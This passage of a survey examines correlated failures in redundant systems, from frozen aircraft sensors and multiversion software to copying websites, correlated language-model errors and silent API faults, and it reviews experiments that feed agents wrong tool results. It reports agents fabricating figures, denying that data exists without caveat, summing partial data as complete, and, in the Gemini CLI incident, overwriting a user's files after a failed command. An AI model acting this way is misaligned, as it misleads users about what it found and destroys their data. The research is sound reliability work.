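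Duplicate sensors can also fail together, as they did on XL Airways Germany Flight 888T. On 27 November 2008, the Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan during a check flight before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand, killing all seven people on board. The official account is *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage (66)* (2010), by the French air accident investigation bureau (BEA). *Hands across the sea* (2011), by the BEA investigators David and Sartorius, explains what happened to the sensors.

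The aircraft had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the freshly painted fuselage without covering these sensors, and water got into two of them. The water froze during the cruise, and both sensors stuck at the same value. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the crew did not know this.

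At about 4,000 feet, the crew reduced thrust to demonstrate the system that keeps the aircraft from reaching too high an angle of attack. They waited for it to act, but the two blocked sensors had disabled it and falsified the display of the speeds at which it should have acted. David and Sartorius conclude that the third sensor still worked, because the stall warning sounded close to the theoretical stall angle. So the aircraft had one correct measurement of the angle, but a comparison of the three would have marked it as the outlier.

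The crash also had causes other than the sensors. The pilots had no training for this kind of flight and improvised the test during the approach. When the captain responded to the stall warning, the horizontal stabiliser was in its full nose-up position, the automatic trim was no longer available, and he did not move the trim wheel. But the rinse was a textbook common cause, because one careless act disabled two devices that were meant to be checked against each other.

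In 2014, a similar fault on an Airbus A321 had the opposite effect. The protection pushed the nose down when it should have stayed idle, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew recovered, according to the security company Pen Test Partners. The on-board fault message identified the third sensor as the problem. On advice from the ground, the crew switched off the unit that processed that sensor's readings, but this changed nothing. The technicians then suggested that the other two sensors had frozen. A two-out-of-three vote assumes that the minority is wrong, so when that assumption is false, the only working sensor gets flagged as faulty.

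### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

A design error has the same effect as the ice, because three copies of one program fail on the same input. In the 1970s, software engineers proposed multiversion programming as a remedy. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority result. The arithmetic above applies if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification without cooperating, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs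 with those of a reference program.

Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the versions had failed independently, two or more should have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed at once.

In the same counts, the average version failed on about 702 inputs in a million. If any two failing versions outvote a correct one, a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed on about 37. That is 19 times better than a single version, which is well worth having where failures have serious consequences. But if the versions had failed independently, the figure would have been about 1, so an engineer who relied on the formula that assumes independence would have overstated the system's reliability by a factor of more than thirty.

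The experiment drew strong criticism, particularly from Algirdas Avizienis and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had pioneered the method. They objected to the programmers' inexperience, the small number of acceptance tests, and the absence of safeguards they considered part of the method. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). They defended their procedure by comparing it with the Los Angeles group's own experiments, which had also used students. They also stressed that they had rejected the assumption of independence only for this one problem and had not said that multiversion programming was useless.

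The critics have a point about the size of the effect, since more testing would probably have removed some of the shared faults. But a stricter procedure would hardly make the failures independent, for a reason that Eckhardt and Lee had given in 1985, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. If $\theta$ is the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a given input, then two versions both fail with probability

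$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

where $E$ is the average over all inputs and $\mathrm{Var}$ the variance. Independence gives only the first term. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose nine inputs in ten are so easy that nobody fails on them, and on the tenth each version fails half the time. The average failure rate is 5%, and independence predicts that two versions both fail 0.25% of the time. The true figure is 2.5%, although no programmer ever spoke to another.

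### Websites that copy each other

An agent that looks up a share price or an arrival time can often choose from dozens of sites, so it might seem to have more redundancy than an airliner. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2012) collected data on 1,000 shares from 55 sources and on 1,200 flights from 38 sources, and examined how often the sources disagreed and which values were right.

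The study found copying among both share sites and flight sites. Some sites openly named the source of their data, while others embedded another site's search form or redirected queries to it. Eleven of the share sites formed a single group. Of the 38 flight sites, 16 belonged to one of five groups, and one group of four was right barely more than half the time. A simple vote counts those four sites separately, although together they add only one unreliable source.

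On flights, the most common value was correct for about 86% of the items. Keeping only one site from each copying group raised this above 90%, even though fewer sites were counted. The flight figures are more trustworthy because Li and colleagues took the airlines' own websites as the standard of truth. For shares, their standard was itself a majority vote among five well-known financial sites, which would hide any error that most of the five shared.

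Their data also show a problem that duplicate sensors don't have. Two sites can both be right and still disagree, for example when one gives a quarterly dividend and the other an annual one under the same label. Mounting two thermometers in one hall ensures that they measure the same thing. With two databases, somebody first has to establish that a field means the same in both, down to the units and the time of day, or comparing them will raise false alarms.

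The web has changed a lot since Li and colleagues collected their data in 2011, so the exact shares of copied sites are surely out of date, but copying has hardly become more difficult.

### Language models that share errors

A second opinion from another language model is easy to get, but the two models' errors are not independent, even when competing companies built them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

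Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their similarity measure adjusts for how often two accurate models agree simply because both are right. On this measure too, models' mistakes became more alike as capability rose. Both studies mostly used exam-style questions and models that are now old, so the percentages may not carry over to current agents. Still, the trend suggests that the most capable models make the least independent errors, which makes voting among them less useful.

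Some designs for reliable agents still depend on consensus. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), who work at Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, make the most ambitious claim in *The Six Sigma Agent*. Their system splits a task into small actions, has five model runs perform each action, groups the results by similarity of meaning, and chooses the largest group. If the vote is too close, the system adds more runs, up to thirteen. The name refers to a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Patel and colleagues report meeting this standard with models that are individually wrong 5% of the time, a 14,700-fold improvement at a fifth of the cost.

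The five-run figure of about 0.1% comes from the majority formula for five voters, and according to an appendix, the defect rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula". The paper doesn't report a number of trials from which anyone could have counted 3.4 defects per million. That figure is the target, not a result of the formula, which gives about 1.0 per million for thirteen voters.

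Everything then depends on independence, and here the paper's own measurements work against it. Patel and colleagues report an error correlation of about 0.4 between runs of the same model and about 0.08 between different model families. With a correlation of 0.08, if one run is wrong, the next is wrong too with a probability of about 13%, instead of the 5% that independence implies. With 0.4 it is 43%. They also derive a bound on the error of a correlated vote:

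$$P_{\text{corr}} \le (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{ind}} + \rho\,p$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation and $P_{\text{ind}}$ the failure rate of an independent vote. At $\rho$ = 0.08 and $p$ = 0.05, the last term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. This is only an upper bound, so the true rate may be lower, but it leaves the claim of 3.4 without support.

The paper nevertheless states that the design tolerates a correlation of about 0.99, which seems to be an algebra mistake. Setting the bound equal to the target and solving for $\rho$ gives a tolerable correlation below 0.00005 for thirteen voters. The paper's formula is the solution for $1-\rho$, the share of errors that must be independent.

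Voting may also fail to reduce errors when some actions are harder than others. In the earlier example, the average error of 5% comes entirely from one action in ten, on which each model is wrong half the time. If the wrong answers agree, a vote among five or thirteen models would still be wrong on half of these hard actions, and the overall error would stay at 5%. Patel and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that models are right more often than not on every action and that their errors rarely coincide. They acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the models share.

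The split vote may be the useful part of their system. In one case study, five runs divided three to two on whether a security report was "Critical" or "High". Four more votes settled it at six to three, and the close result prompted a human review. Disagreement between runs is good evidence that a question is hard or ambiguous, even when agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

None of this helps when the error is in a tool's output. If five runs query the same database and all receive 120 instead of 30, they will all vote for 120, and the unanimous result will look like the most reliable in the task. The system then passes the figure on to later steps as one of its "verified facts". Dip and colleagues did not test voting, but their results suggest that it would usually fail to correct such an error. When a catalogue API returned false counts, six of their seven open models,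 from four different developers, gave wrong answers in 77% to 87% of runs.

### When there is only one source

Many of the facts that agents need have only one source. A hotel's booking system is the only place that records whether room 12 is free on Friday, and a company's ledger is the only full record of what it has paid. Operators keep replicas of such databases to protect against disk failure. But wrong entries are copied to the replica too, so comparing it with the original can reveal only copying errors.

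The remaining option is to repeat the call, and Dip and colleagues tested two versions of this. In "blind retry", the harness sends every call twice and shows the agent only the second response. In "re-query", the harness repeats the query and shows the agent both responses. On count tasks with faults that repeat on every call, agents gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs without any safeguard, 74.4% with blind retry and 74.9% with re-query. These differences are well within the noise. Re-query may even be harmful in principle, because two identical numbers look like confirmation.

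They also ran blind retry on ToolMaze, another group's benchmark of multi-step workflows. Some silent faults in ToolMaze clear after the first call, and the second call does help there.

| Silent fault | Measure | Without retry | With blind retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every call, count tasks | Wrong answers | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Misnamed filter, nine real APIs | Wrong answers | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| First call only, ToolMaze | Tasks completed | 39.9% | 60.4% |
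| First two calls, ToolMaze | Tasks completed | 32.5% | 56.0% |
| On every call, ToolMaze | Tasks completed | 25.6% | 27.0% |

The gain on short faults is large, and for faults of two calls it appeared in all seven models. Dip and colleagues had predicted that blind retry would do little against a two-call fault, because both copies of the first request still return the wrong value. It helped anyway, probably because sending every call twice gets through the faulty calls sooner, so the agent's next attempt succeeds.

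A harness can't determine in advance which row of the table applies, because a single wrong response looks the same whether the fault will clear in a second or has been in the code for years. Retrying everything would be reasonable if retries had no drawbacks, and for a thermometer they have almost none, because reading it twice doesn't change the temperature.

Repeating a tool call can also repeat its effects. In the ToolMaze runs, blind retry repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run. The average was 0.24 for Dip and colleagues' harness, which repeats a call only when its result fails a check. An obvious precaution is to retry only calls that read data. For calls that change something, some services accept a unique key with each request, so that a second payment order with the same key has no further effect. The key doesn't make the second response any better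 as evidence, though.

### Which second sources help

A second source is useful to the extent that it can be right when the first is wrong. One way it can do this is by getting its information from a different origin. A traveller who wants to know whether a flight has landed gains little from another website that resells the airline's data. The airport's arrivals log is better, because someone at the airport recorded the landing separately. The number of steps between a source and the event matters less than whether the two sources rely on the same intermediate record.

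Even with a single source, a different method can help if the fault lies in the method. Dip and colleagues tested this with a version of their harness that recomputes a suspect count by another route through the same API. In one test, the API lost some records while paging through its results, and the recount returned the correct number in all 36 tasks. In another, part of the database did not respond, and the recount was wrong in 34 of 36, presumably because every route through the API needed the missing part. The equivalent for sensors is to measure a quantity by a different physical principle. For example, a pilot can compare the altitude from air pressure with the altitude from satellite navigation, which isn't affected by water in a pressure tube.

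When a fact seems to have only one source, the best second source is often a record kept by another party. A company may have only one ledger, but each payment in it also appears on a bank statement and in the recipient's books. The bank and the recipient record the payment for their own purposes, and each would notice a mistake that costs it money. This is why accountants have reconciled ledgers with bank statements for centuries. An agent that has just booked a hotel could likewise look for the hotel's own confirmation, which is better evidence than a second query to the travel agency's system. But if the hotel's message only repeats what the agency sent, it will also repeat the agency's errors, such as a wrong date.

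It is often hard to tell from outside whether two sources are separate, but shared mistakes are a clue that they aren't. Two good sources will agree on most correct values whether or not they are connected, so that agreement proves little. But there are many ways to be wrong, so two sources that repeatedly give the same unusual wrong value have probably copied it. Mapmakers have long checked for copying by drawing a street that doesn't exist and looking for it on their competitors' maps. A harness that logs past errors could apply the same test to its tools, though it would need a way to find out afterwards which answers were wrong.

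## Field measurements: how real tools return wrong results

Most of the silent faults described so far came from test APIs that researchers had broken on purpose. In 2026, two groups looked for such faults in real services. *SilentProbe* analysed public API documentation and sent altered requests to commercial services, while Dip and colleagues tried similar requests on public research databases. Most of the faults they found arose when a server didn't recognise part of a request but responded anyway.

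### What a program can check in advance

An API's documentation lists the parameters that a request may contain, such as a person's seniority or a range of company sizes. Many providers publish this list in OpenAPI, a standard machine-readable format. If the document gives a parameter's permitted values as a formal list, called an enumeration, any program can reject other values before sending the request. An ordinary program can't do this when the values appear only in a descriptive sentence, so the caller has to read the sentence and comply.

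*SilentProbe* automatically audited 2,501 public OpenAPI documents with 721,320 parameters. Only 7.5% of the parameters had an enumeration, and 15.2% had any constraint that a program could check, such as a numeric limit or a fixed format. For 29.4% there was no description either. In 40.1% of the documents, the audit found at least one rule in the descriptions that was missing from the formal part.

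The low figure of 15.2% makes the problem look worse than it is, because many parameters, such as a surname or a search phrase, have no list of permitted values to publish. The audit found a vocabulary, format or limit stated only in prose for at most 2.4% of parameters. The share of documents with at least one such rule is much higher because the average document has 288 parameters. However, the audit recognised only clearly worded rules, so it probably missed some.

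The researchers repeated the audit on 1,966 parameters of commercial services and found vocabularies stated only in prose eight times as often as in the first audit. They think this is because software generates many public documents from source code, which already contains the list of values, while people who write descriptions for agents by hand tend to put the values in a sentence. If so, the problem is worst in the documentation that agents are most likely to read.

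### Three calls to the same service

The study's main example is a search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The service expects "vp" for the seniority and a comma in the employee range.

| Seniority | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | left out | 160,884 |

All four responses carried code 200 and no error message. The service doesn't recognize the term "vice_president", so it returns an empty result, which *SilentProbe* calls a silent empty. When the company-size range contains a hyphen, the service ignores the range and counts vice presidents at companies of every size. The study calls this a silent drop. The drop is more dangerous because an empty result may look suspicious, while a count of 160,884 looks like an ordinary answer even though most of the people in it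 work at companies outside the requested range.

One response alone doesn't reveal either fault, so the probe compares three calls:

1. The base call leaves out the parameter under test.
2. The valid call adds the parameter with a value that the service accepts.
3. The altered call replaces that value with a plausible variant.

For company size, the three calls use no range, the range with the comma, and the range with the hyphen. The probe reduces each response to a signature (the number of results and a fingerprint of the first five) and then applies fixed rules.

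| Response to the altered call | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An error message | Honest error |
| Same signature as the valid call | No fault, the server understood the variant |
| No results, although the valid call has some | Silent empty |
| Same signature as the base call | Silent drop |
| Anything else | Silent coercion, the server took the value to mean something else |

A program derives the variants from the documentation and a short list of synonyms. It changes capitalization, swaps hyphens for underscores, adds a plural ending or misspells the parameter's name, because these are mistakes a language model might make.

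Live services complicate the comparison because their results can change between identical calls. One query returned 3,216,043 results and, two calls later, 3,216,042. The researchers therefore sent each base call twice and allowed for small changes. Five of the 47 repeats still didn't match, so they discarded all 37 altered calls to those endpoints (an endpoint is an API address with one function). Seventeen of the 37 had looked like silent coercion, so without this precaution the researchers would have reported noise as a fault. Another vendor used the error code for an invalid request when it was slowing down a frequent caller, so the researchers repeated every request that returned this code to find out which had happened.

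### Who raises the error

The final results cover 219 altered calls to 27 vendors. The servers handled some of these calls correctly despite the changes. Among the rest, all 111 calls that broke a machine-checkable rule returned an explicit error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently. The paper's breakdown by vendor adds up to 64 of 82 instead, perhaps because it still includes the endpoints with unstable results. Using those figures would raise the share of silent failures from 72% to 78%, which doesn't affect the conclusion.

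The perfect score for machine-checkable rules should be interpreted more cautiously. The researchers reached every vendor through Monid, a company that sells access to many APIs through a single gateway. The gateway checks each request against the published schema, and it raised 110 of the 111 errors itself, so those requests never reached the vendor. The study therefore shows that a gateway enforces machine-checkable rules and lets through requests that break other rules, but it can't show how the vendors would have responded to the requests the gateway rejected.

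All four researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. They point out that the findings are unflattering to the vendors behind the gateway rather than favourable to the gateway. This is only partly convincing, since Monid's own validator produced nearly all the honest errors. But they have released an identifier for each call that others can use to retrieve the original response. Outside evidence also supports the main finding.

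Dip and colleagues sent queries directly to 15 public research APIs. For each API, they compared an unfiltered query, a correctly filtered query and two or three queries with a plausible but wrong filter name. For example, a gene database run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) expects the organism inside the search text, as "human[orgn]", but a caller might reasonably send "organism=human" as a separate parameter. Ten of the 15 APIs ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with HTTP status code 200.

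| API | Contents | Count returned | Correct count | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL | Drug-like molecules | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 |
| UniProtKB | Proteins | 55,460 | 666 | 83 |
| NCBI gene | Genes | 37,885 | 1,567 | 24 |
| DataCite | Research datasets | 609,191 | 216,660 | 2.8 |
| iNaturalist | Wildlife sightings | 18,185 | 11,212 | 1.6 |

A chemist might notice that a count is 691 times too large, but hardly anyone would question the iNaturalist figure.

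At least nine of these ten APIs publish a list of their parameters, yet they accepted names that weren't on it. So a machine-readable rule prevents silent faults only if some program checks requests against it. Monid's gateway doesn't reliably make this check either. When the researchers sent an undeclared parameter through it to five endpoints, four ignored it and returned normal results.

Dip and colleagues looked for two other silent faults on the 14 APIs they could test. Three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, such as a mistyped year. Six returned fewer records per page than requested, without an error. In all, 11 of the 15 APIs had at least one silent fault. The other four (OpenAlex, Crossref, openFDA and Semantic Scholar) returned an error for every flawed request the researchers tested on them.

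Silent faults are partly a design choice. An API can handle unknown parameters strictly, by rejecting them, or leniently, by ignoring them, and both approaches have long had supporters. A lenient server that discards a filter may be working as its programmers intended, unlike a stuck thermometer, which has failed to do what its maker designed it to do.

### What agents sent and what users were told

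To find out whether agents make such mistakes, *SilentProbe* gave twelve language models tasks in everyday English and ran their calls on a live people-search service. The tasks involved three filters, all with rules stated only in prose. The descriptions of two filters spelled out the accepted terms, and the models' values failed silently in only 9 of 178 attempts. The description of the third, a person's department, gave just one example, "executive", out of about eighteen accepted terms. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term that the service didn't accept.

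It's hard to see how the agents could have chosen better terms. The service accepts "hr" but not "human_resources", and "it" but not "security". The researchers had to find the accepted terms by trial and error, and none of those they found clearly means "engineering". Experience with other services doesn't help much either, because this one returns nothing for the seniority "vp", which was the correct term in the earlier example. When the researchers listed the accepted terms in the schema as an enumeration, the failures disappeared.

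In a further experiment, the models saw the service's response, could try again, and then answered the user. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result caused by the wrong term. Another language model classified the answers. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without any caveat. One answer was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In 12%, the agent invented a figure, such as about 120,000 people working in human resources at US companies.

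The agents tried a different value in only 11 of the 94 runs, and none of these attempts found the right data. When looking for information security staff, they tried "information security", then "security" and "cybersecurity", all of which return nothing because the accepted value is "it". One agent tried to fix the silent empty by removing the filter, which created a silent drop and returned 42.6 million unfiltered records.

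*SilentProbe* counts only these 11 runs as having detected the problem, which is probably too strict. Most answers contained some caveat, and at least one suggested that the department filter might need a different value. Such an answer is more honest than a flat denial, but the user can do little with it because she knows even less about the service's vocabulary than the agent does.

### Requests that ask for too little

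The researchers repeated the experiment with two more vendors, and none of the 355 tool calls wrongly returned an empty result without an error. One service didn't document the values its language filter accepted, but the models still filled it in correctly because they all used standard codes such as "en" and "fr".

The other service searches for used and new cars. Its documentation describes the condition filter as "used or new", but the service also accepts "cpo" for certified pre-owned cars, which are used cars that come with a manufacturer's inspection and warranty. When a user asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent "used" in all 23 attempts. The service returned 21 plausible cars, but the request had not limited them to certified ones. *SilentProbe* calls this a semantic downgrade, because the caller weakens its request to fit the documented terms.

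Comparing signatures can't detect this error, because the request is valid and the result isn't empty and differs from the unfiltered result, as it should. The count identity wouldn't detect it either. The request doesn't match the user's words, so finding the error requires knowing what the user wanted. A schema can't provide that, although a complete list of conditions would have made the mistake less likely.

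### Why a failure rate per hour does not fit

A sensor's manufacturer can state how often the device fails, for example once in a million hours of operation. This figure makes sense for random faults because their rate is fairly steady across thousands of devices. An engineer can use it to calculate how many spares to keep and how often to inspect the plant.

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires calculations of this kind for random hardware failures. At its strictest level, a safety function that operates continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Systematic failures have no meaningful rate to calculate, so the standard instead prescribes methods for specifying, reviewing and testing the system. These methods become more demanding as the possible harm increases.

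The silent faults in both studies are systematic. A request for "human_resources" always fails, regardless of the time of day or how long the server has been running, while a request for "hr" always succeeds. Of the three people-search filters, the department filter failed in every attempt and the other two failed in 5% of attempts. Pooling all the attempts gives a failure rate of 36%, which doesn't describe the department filter or the other two, and would change with the mix of questions.

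The rate also depends on the caller. When the researchers showed the models all twenty parameters of an endpoint, two models filled in a value they couldn't know, such as a page marker, in every call. Five other models never did so in 72 attempts each. When Dip and colleagues gave agents correct documentation for nine research APIs, 92.1% of the answers were right. With one filter name changed in the documentation, 3.5% were right on the same servers.

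One could count failures per request instead of per hour. IEC 61508 uses a similar measure for devices that act only on demand, such as a valve that must close in an emergency. This works for the valve because every demand is much the same. For an API, the failure rate would hold only for one mix of requests, and it could change whenever the user switched to another model or the provider rewrote a sentence of documentation.

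Tools can also fail at random, for example when a server is overloaded, and sensors can have design errors. But a thermometer measures only temperature, so its maker can test it over the full range of temperatures before selling it, whereas the provider of a search service can't test every request that a language model might write.

### A folder that did not exist

Mistaking failure for success does more harm when the tool changes something. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, which relies on the user's own report, describes a case from July 2025. Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. Its move commands then overwrote all but one of the files, and the agent couldn't restore them.

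It is unclear exactly what went wrong. Gupta described himself as a "curious product manager", not a developer, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which relays a Mashable report. The agent told him afterwards that the command had "likely failed silently", but this was only a guess. Gupta attributed the loss to how Windows handles a move to a missing folder, and noted that he had written this analysis with AI help and hardly knew the command himself. Readers disputed his analysis in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single file name, and another that the overwritten file should still have been on the desktop but wasn't. Gupta has since deleted his GitHub post, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse*.

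So we can't tell from this case whether the fault was silent or the agent overlooked an error message. Either way, listing the contents of the parent folder before moving anything would have shown that the new folder was missing. Engineers take the same precaution with important valves, which often have a switch that reports whether the valve has closed, so the controller doesn't have to assume that its command worked.

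### What the audits cannot measure

Neither study shows how often agents encounter silent faults in ordinary use. That rate depends on how often agents write each kind of flawed request, and in the probes the researchers chose the flaws. *SilentProbe* also selected the department filter because its vocabulary was largely hidden. That filter failed in every attempt, while the filters of the two additional vendors never silently returned an empty result. An average over the three vendors would therefore mostly reflect how the researchers chose them.

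The samples are narrow as well. *SilentProbe* tested only services available through Monid that read data and cost at most two cents per call. Three vendors account for more than half of the silent failures in its breakdown by vendor. Dip and colleagues tested mainly scientific databases, which may well be less strict than a bank's payment system, and they counted an API as faulty if it ignored even one of the wrong names they tried.

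Some of the errors run in the other direction. *SilentProbe* excluded 42 of its 135 parameters because adding a valid value didn't change the result. This can happen because every record already meets the condition, or because the server always discards the filter, which would be a serious silent fault. The researchers checked 19 free-text parameters separately for this fault. Nine seemed to have no effect, but the researchers could be sure about only two, where the search covered more than 246 million records and a working filter would almost certainly have changed the count. The other seven searches covered only 2 to 50 records, so an unchanged result didn't show whether the filter worked.

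The two probes also don't test the data itself. They can show that a service ignored a filter for India, but not that its population figure for India is fifteen years old.

Simulated tools can't fill these gaps. Some benchmarks use a language model to imitate APIs, but *SilentProbe* points out that the imitation follows the documentation, so it won't reproduce an undocumented fault such as a server discarding a filter. Logs from agents in daily use would be better evidence, but a silent fault leaves the same entry as a success. A company can count timeouts by searching its logs for error codes, but to count ignored filters it would have to resend the old requests without the filters and compare the results, and by then the data may have changed.

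## Controlled experiments: agents given wrong tool results

When an agent fails on a live service, nobody can rerun the same moment with a correct tool result to see what would have happened. Researchers therefore falsify a tool's output and compare the run with one in which the tool worked. Engineers call this fault injection and have long used it to test computers and control systems. The results with agents seem to conflict. In some experiments, a single wrong value halves the success rate, while in others most agents still reach the right answer.

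### From a broken calculator to longer tasks

In 2024, Sun and colleagues tested five language models with a broken calculator, a design that later experiments followed. They gave each model 300 equations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with calculator results in which they had changed a digit, shifted the magnitude or flipped the sign. The models could solve many of the equations unaided, but their accuracy fell far lower, by up to 47%, when they were given a false result. The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it.

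A short warning helped some models a great deal. When the prompt said that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked for verification, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81%. Gemini 1.5 started at 93% and gained only two points. (Both figures are for prompts that also asked the model to reason step by step.)

The calculator is an unusually easy case because a model can do the sum itself, whereas it can't work out a customer's order history by reasoning. Later experiments therefore place the fault in the middle of a longer task, usually in a fact the model can't get any other way, without asking the model to judge the result.

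Warnings have a less certain effect in this setting. Kraishan told two models to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. Together they noticed 60.6% of the silent faults without this instruction and 59.6% with it. He suggests that judging a single output on request is easier than spotting an anomaly while carrying out a plan. But in *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a warning that also explained what to do when a tool failed, and it raised the scores of all nine models they tested on their benchmark, ToolMaze, by 1.5% to 20.8%. The agents still completed far fewer tasks than with working tools.

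### The same step with a right value, a wrong value or an error

Agents that run freely meet the fault at different points and with different information, which makes them hard to compare. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) avoided this by replaying recordings. It ran nine workflows from an online retail business on inputs from the business's logs, recorded every tool call, and cut each recording off at a chosen step. The agent received the shortened recording as its own history and continued from there.

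Each cut-off recording came in three versions, which differed only in whether the result at the chosen step was correct, plausible but wrong, or an obvious failure. In the paper's example of a wrong value, a person mostly watches local football, but a profile tool describes them as interested in "blockchain" because one of the videos mentioned fan tokens. Zhang and colleagues built 167 such sets of three and ran ten models on all of them.

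| Result at the chosen step | Tasks completed, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Correct value | 71.6% to 82.7% |
| Obvious failure | 50.7% to 56.4% |
| Plausible wrong value | 27.7% to 40.3% |

Every model did worse with the wrong value than with the obvious failure. The most resistant, Claude Opus 4.8, kept 53% of its normal success rate, and the average was 42%.

The agents could have avoided most of this damage by calling the tool again with the same request, which would have returned the correct value because only the recorded result was wrong. They called the tool again in only 147 of at most 1,670 runs with a silent fault, and obtained the correct value in 87 of those 147.

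Some wrong values did much more harm than others. Agents kept 18% of their normal success when the falsified value was a category that was too broad or too narrow, compared with 61% when it was a similar but wrong item. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent can check an item's number or identifier against the tool's response, but can notice a wrong category only if it remembers the rest of the case. A wrong category would also pass any schema check, since it is still a valid category.

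Kraishan measured how often agents noticed a fault, running six models on 24 tasks for a total of 1,920 runs. Another language model, which wasn't told whether there had been a fault, read what the agent wrote after the faulty result. It judged that the agent had treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a silent fault.

It also found complaints in 26.8% of the runs in which the call had worked. This is a false-alarm rate, like the tank residual's, so some of the 58.8% of silent-fault runs with complaints would have had them anyway. Silent faults raised the complaint rate by 32 percentage points over this baseline, and error messages raised it by 64.5.

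Detection rates for the three kinds of error message were within a point of each other, although one required a retry, another a different tool and the third a corrected parameter. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the presence of an error message than to the content of a result.

In RITE, the agents noticed only 21% to 34% of the silent faults. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter definition that required the agent to identify the anomaly and act on it, so the two studies' figures aren't comparable. Agents met this definition only about half the time, even when the failures were obvious.

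### Partial data and denied access

A failed run is much less harmful if the agent admits that it failed. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* separates honest failures from fabricated answers using the RetryRealistic test bed, in which four models worked on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. A separate model compared each final answer with the truth. It counted an answer as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent gave no result or said it couldn't get the data.

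In 2,100 runs with faults, the share of fabricated answers varied with the fault and with the model, from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

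In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 "across all rows", when the true figure was 48,750.

The 38.3% probably understates the danger, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the fault changed nothing, for example when the query returned only one row. If every fabrication came from the runs where data was missing, the rate in those runs would be about 56%.

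Faults differ in several ways at once, so the researchers also ran a comparison that kept the task, the tool and the moment of the fault the same and changed only the content of the response. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after a refusal. This is good evidence that the content itself misleads them.

The researchers call the mechanism silent ingestion, because the agent accepts the data when it arrives and bases later steps on it. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once. Repeating it would not have helped, since both faults returned the same kind of bad data every time, but in each task the agent could have reached the answer another way.

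The paper also says that the type of fault determines how an agent fails more than the choice of model does. This holds in its data, but both effects are small. Fault type accounts for 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and model for 3.8%, so most of it comes from something else, presumably the task and chance.

### Model size and reasoning

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) compared two open models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. They found no sign that the larger model coped better with faulty tools, although larger models do better on most tasks. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. They tested each model in three agent frameworks, for a total of 1,350 runs on 25 tasks.

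To choose a realistic mix of faults, Iannillo and colleagues had a language model classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source MCP projects. Of the failures they used, 71.2% were explicit errors, 19.1% were wrong content without an error, and the rest were late or missing responses. In 91.3% of cases the fault lasted until someone fixed it.

When they injected faults in these proportions, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one, though the margin of error is wide enough that either model could have a real advantage. The larger model also finished slightly fewer tasks under faults, 91.1% against 95.6%, but that difference could be chance.

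The result also provides little evidence about silent faults, since they made up only a fifth of the mix. They may well be more common than that in practice, because people can only report failures they notice.

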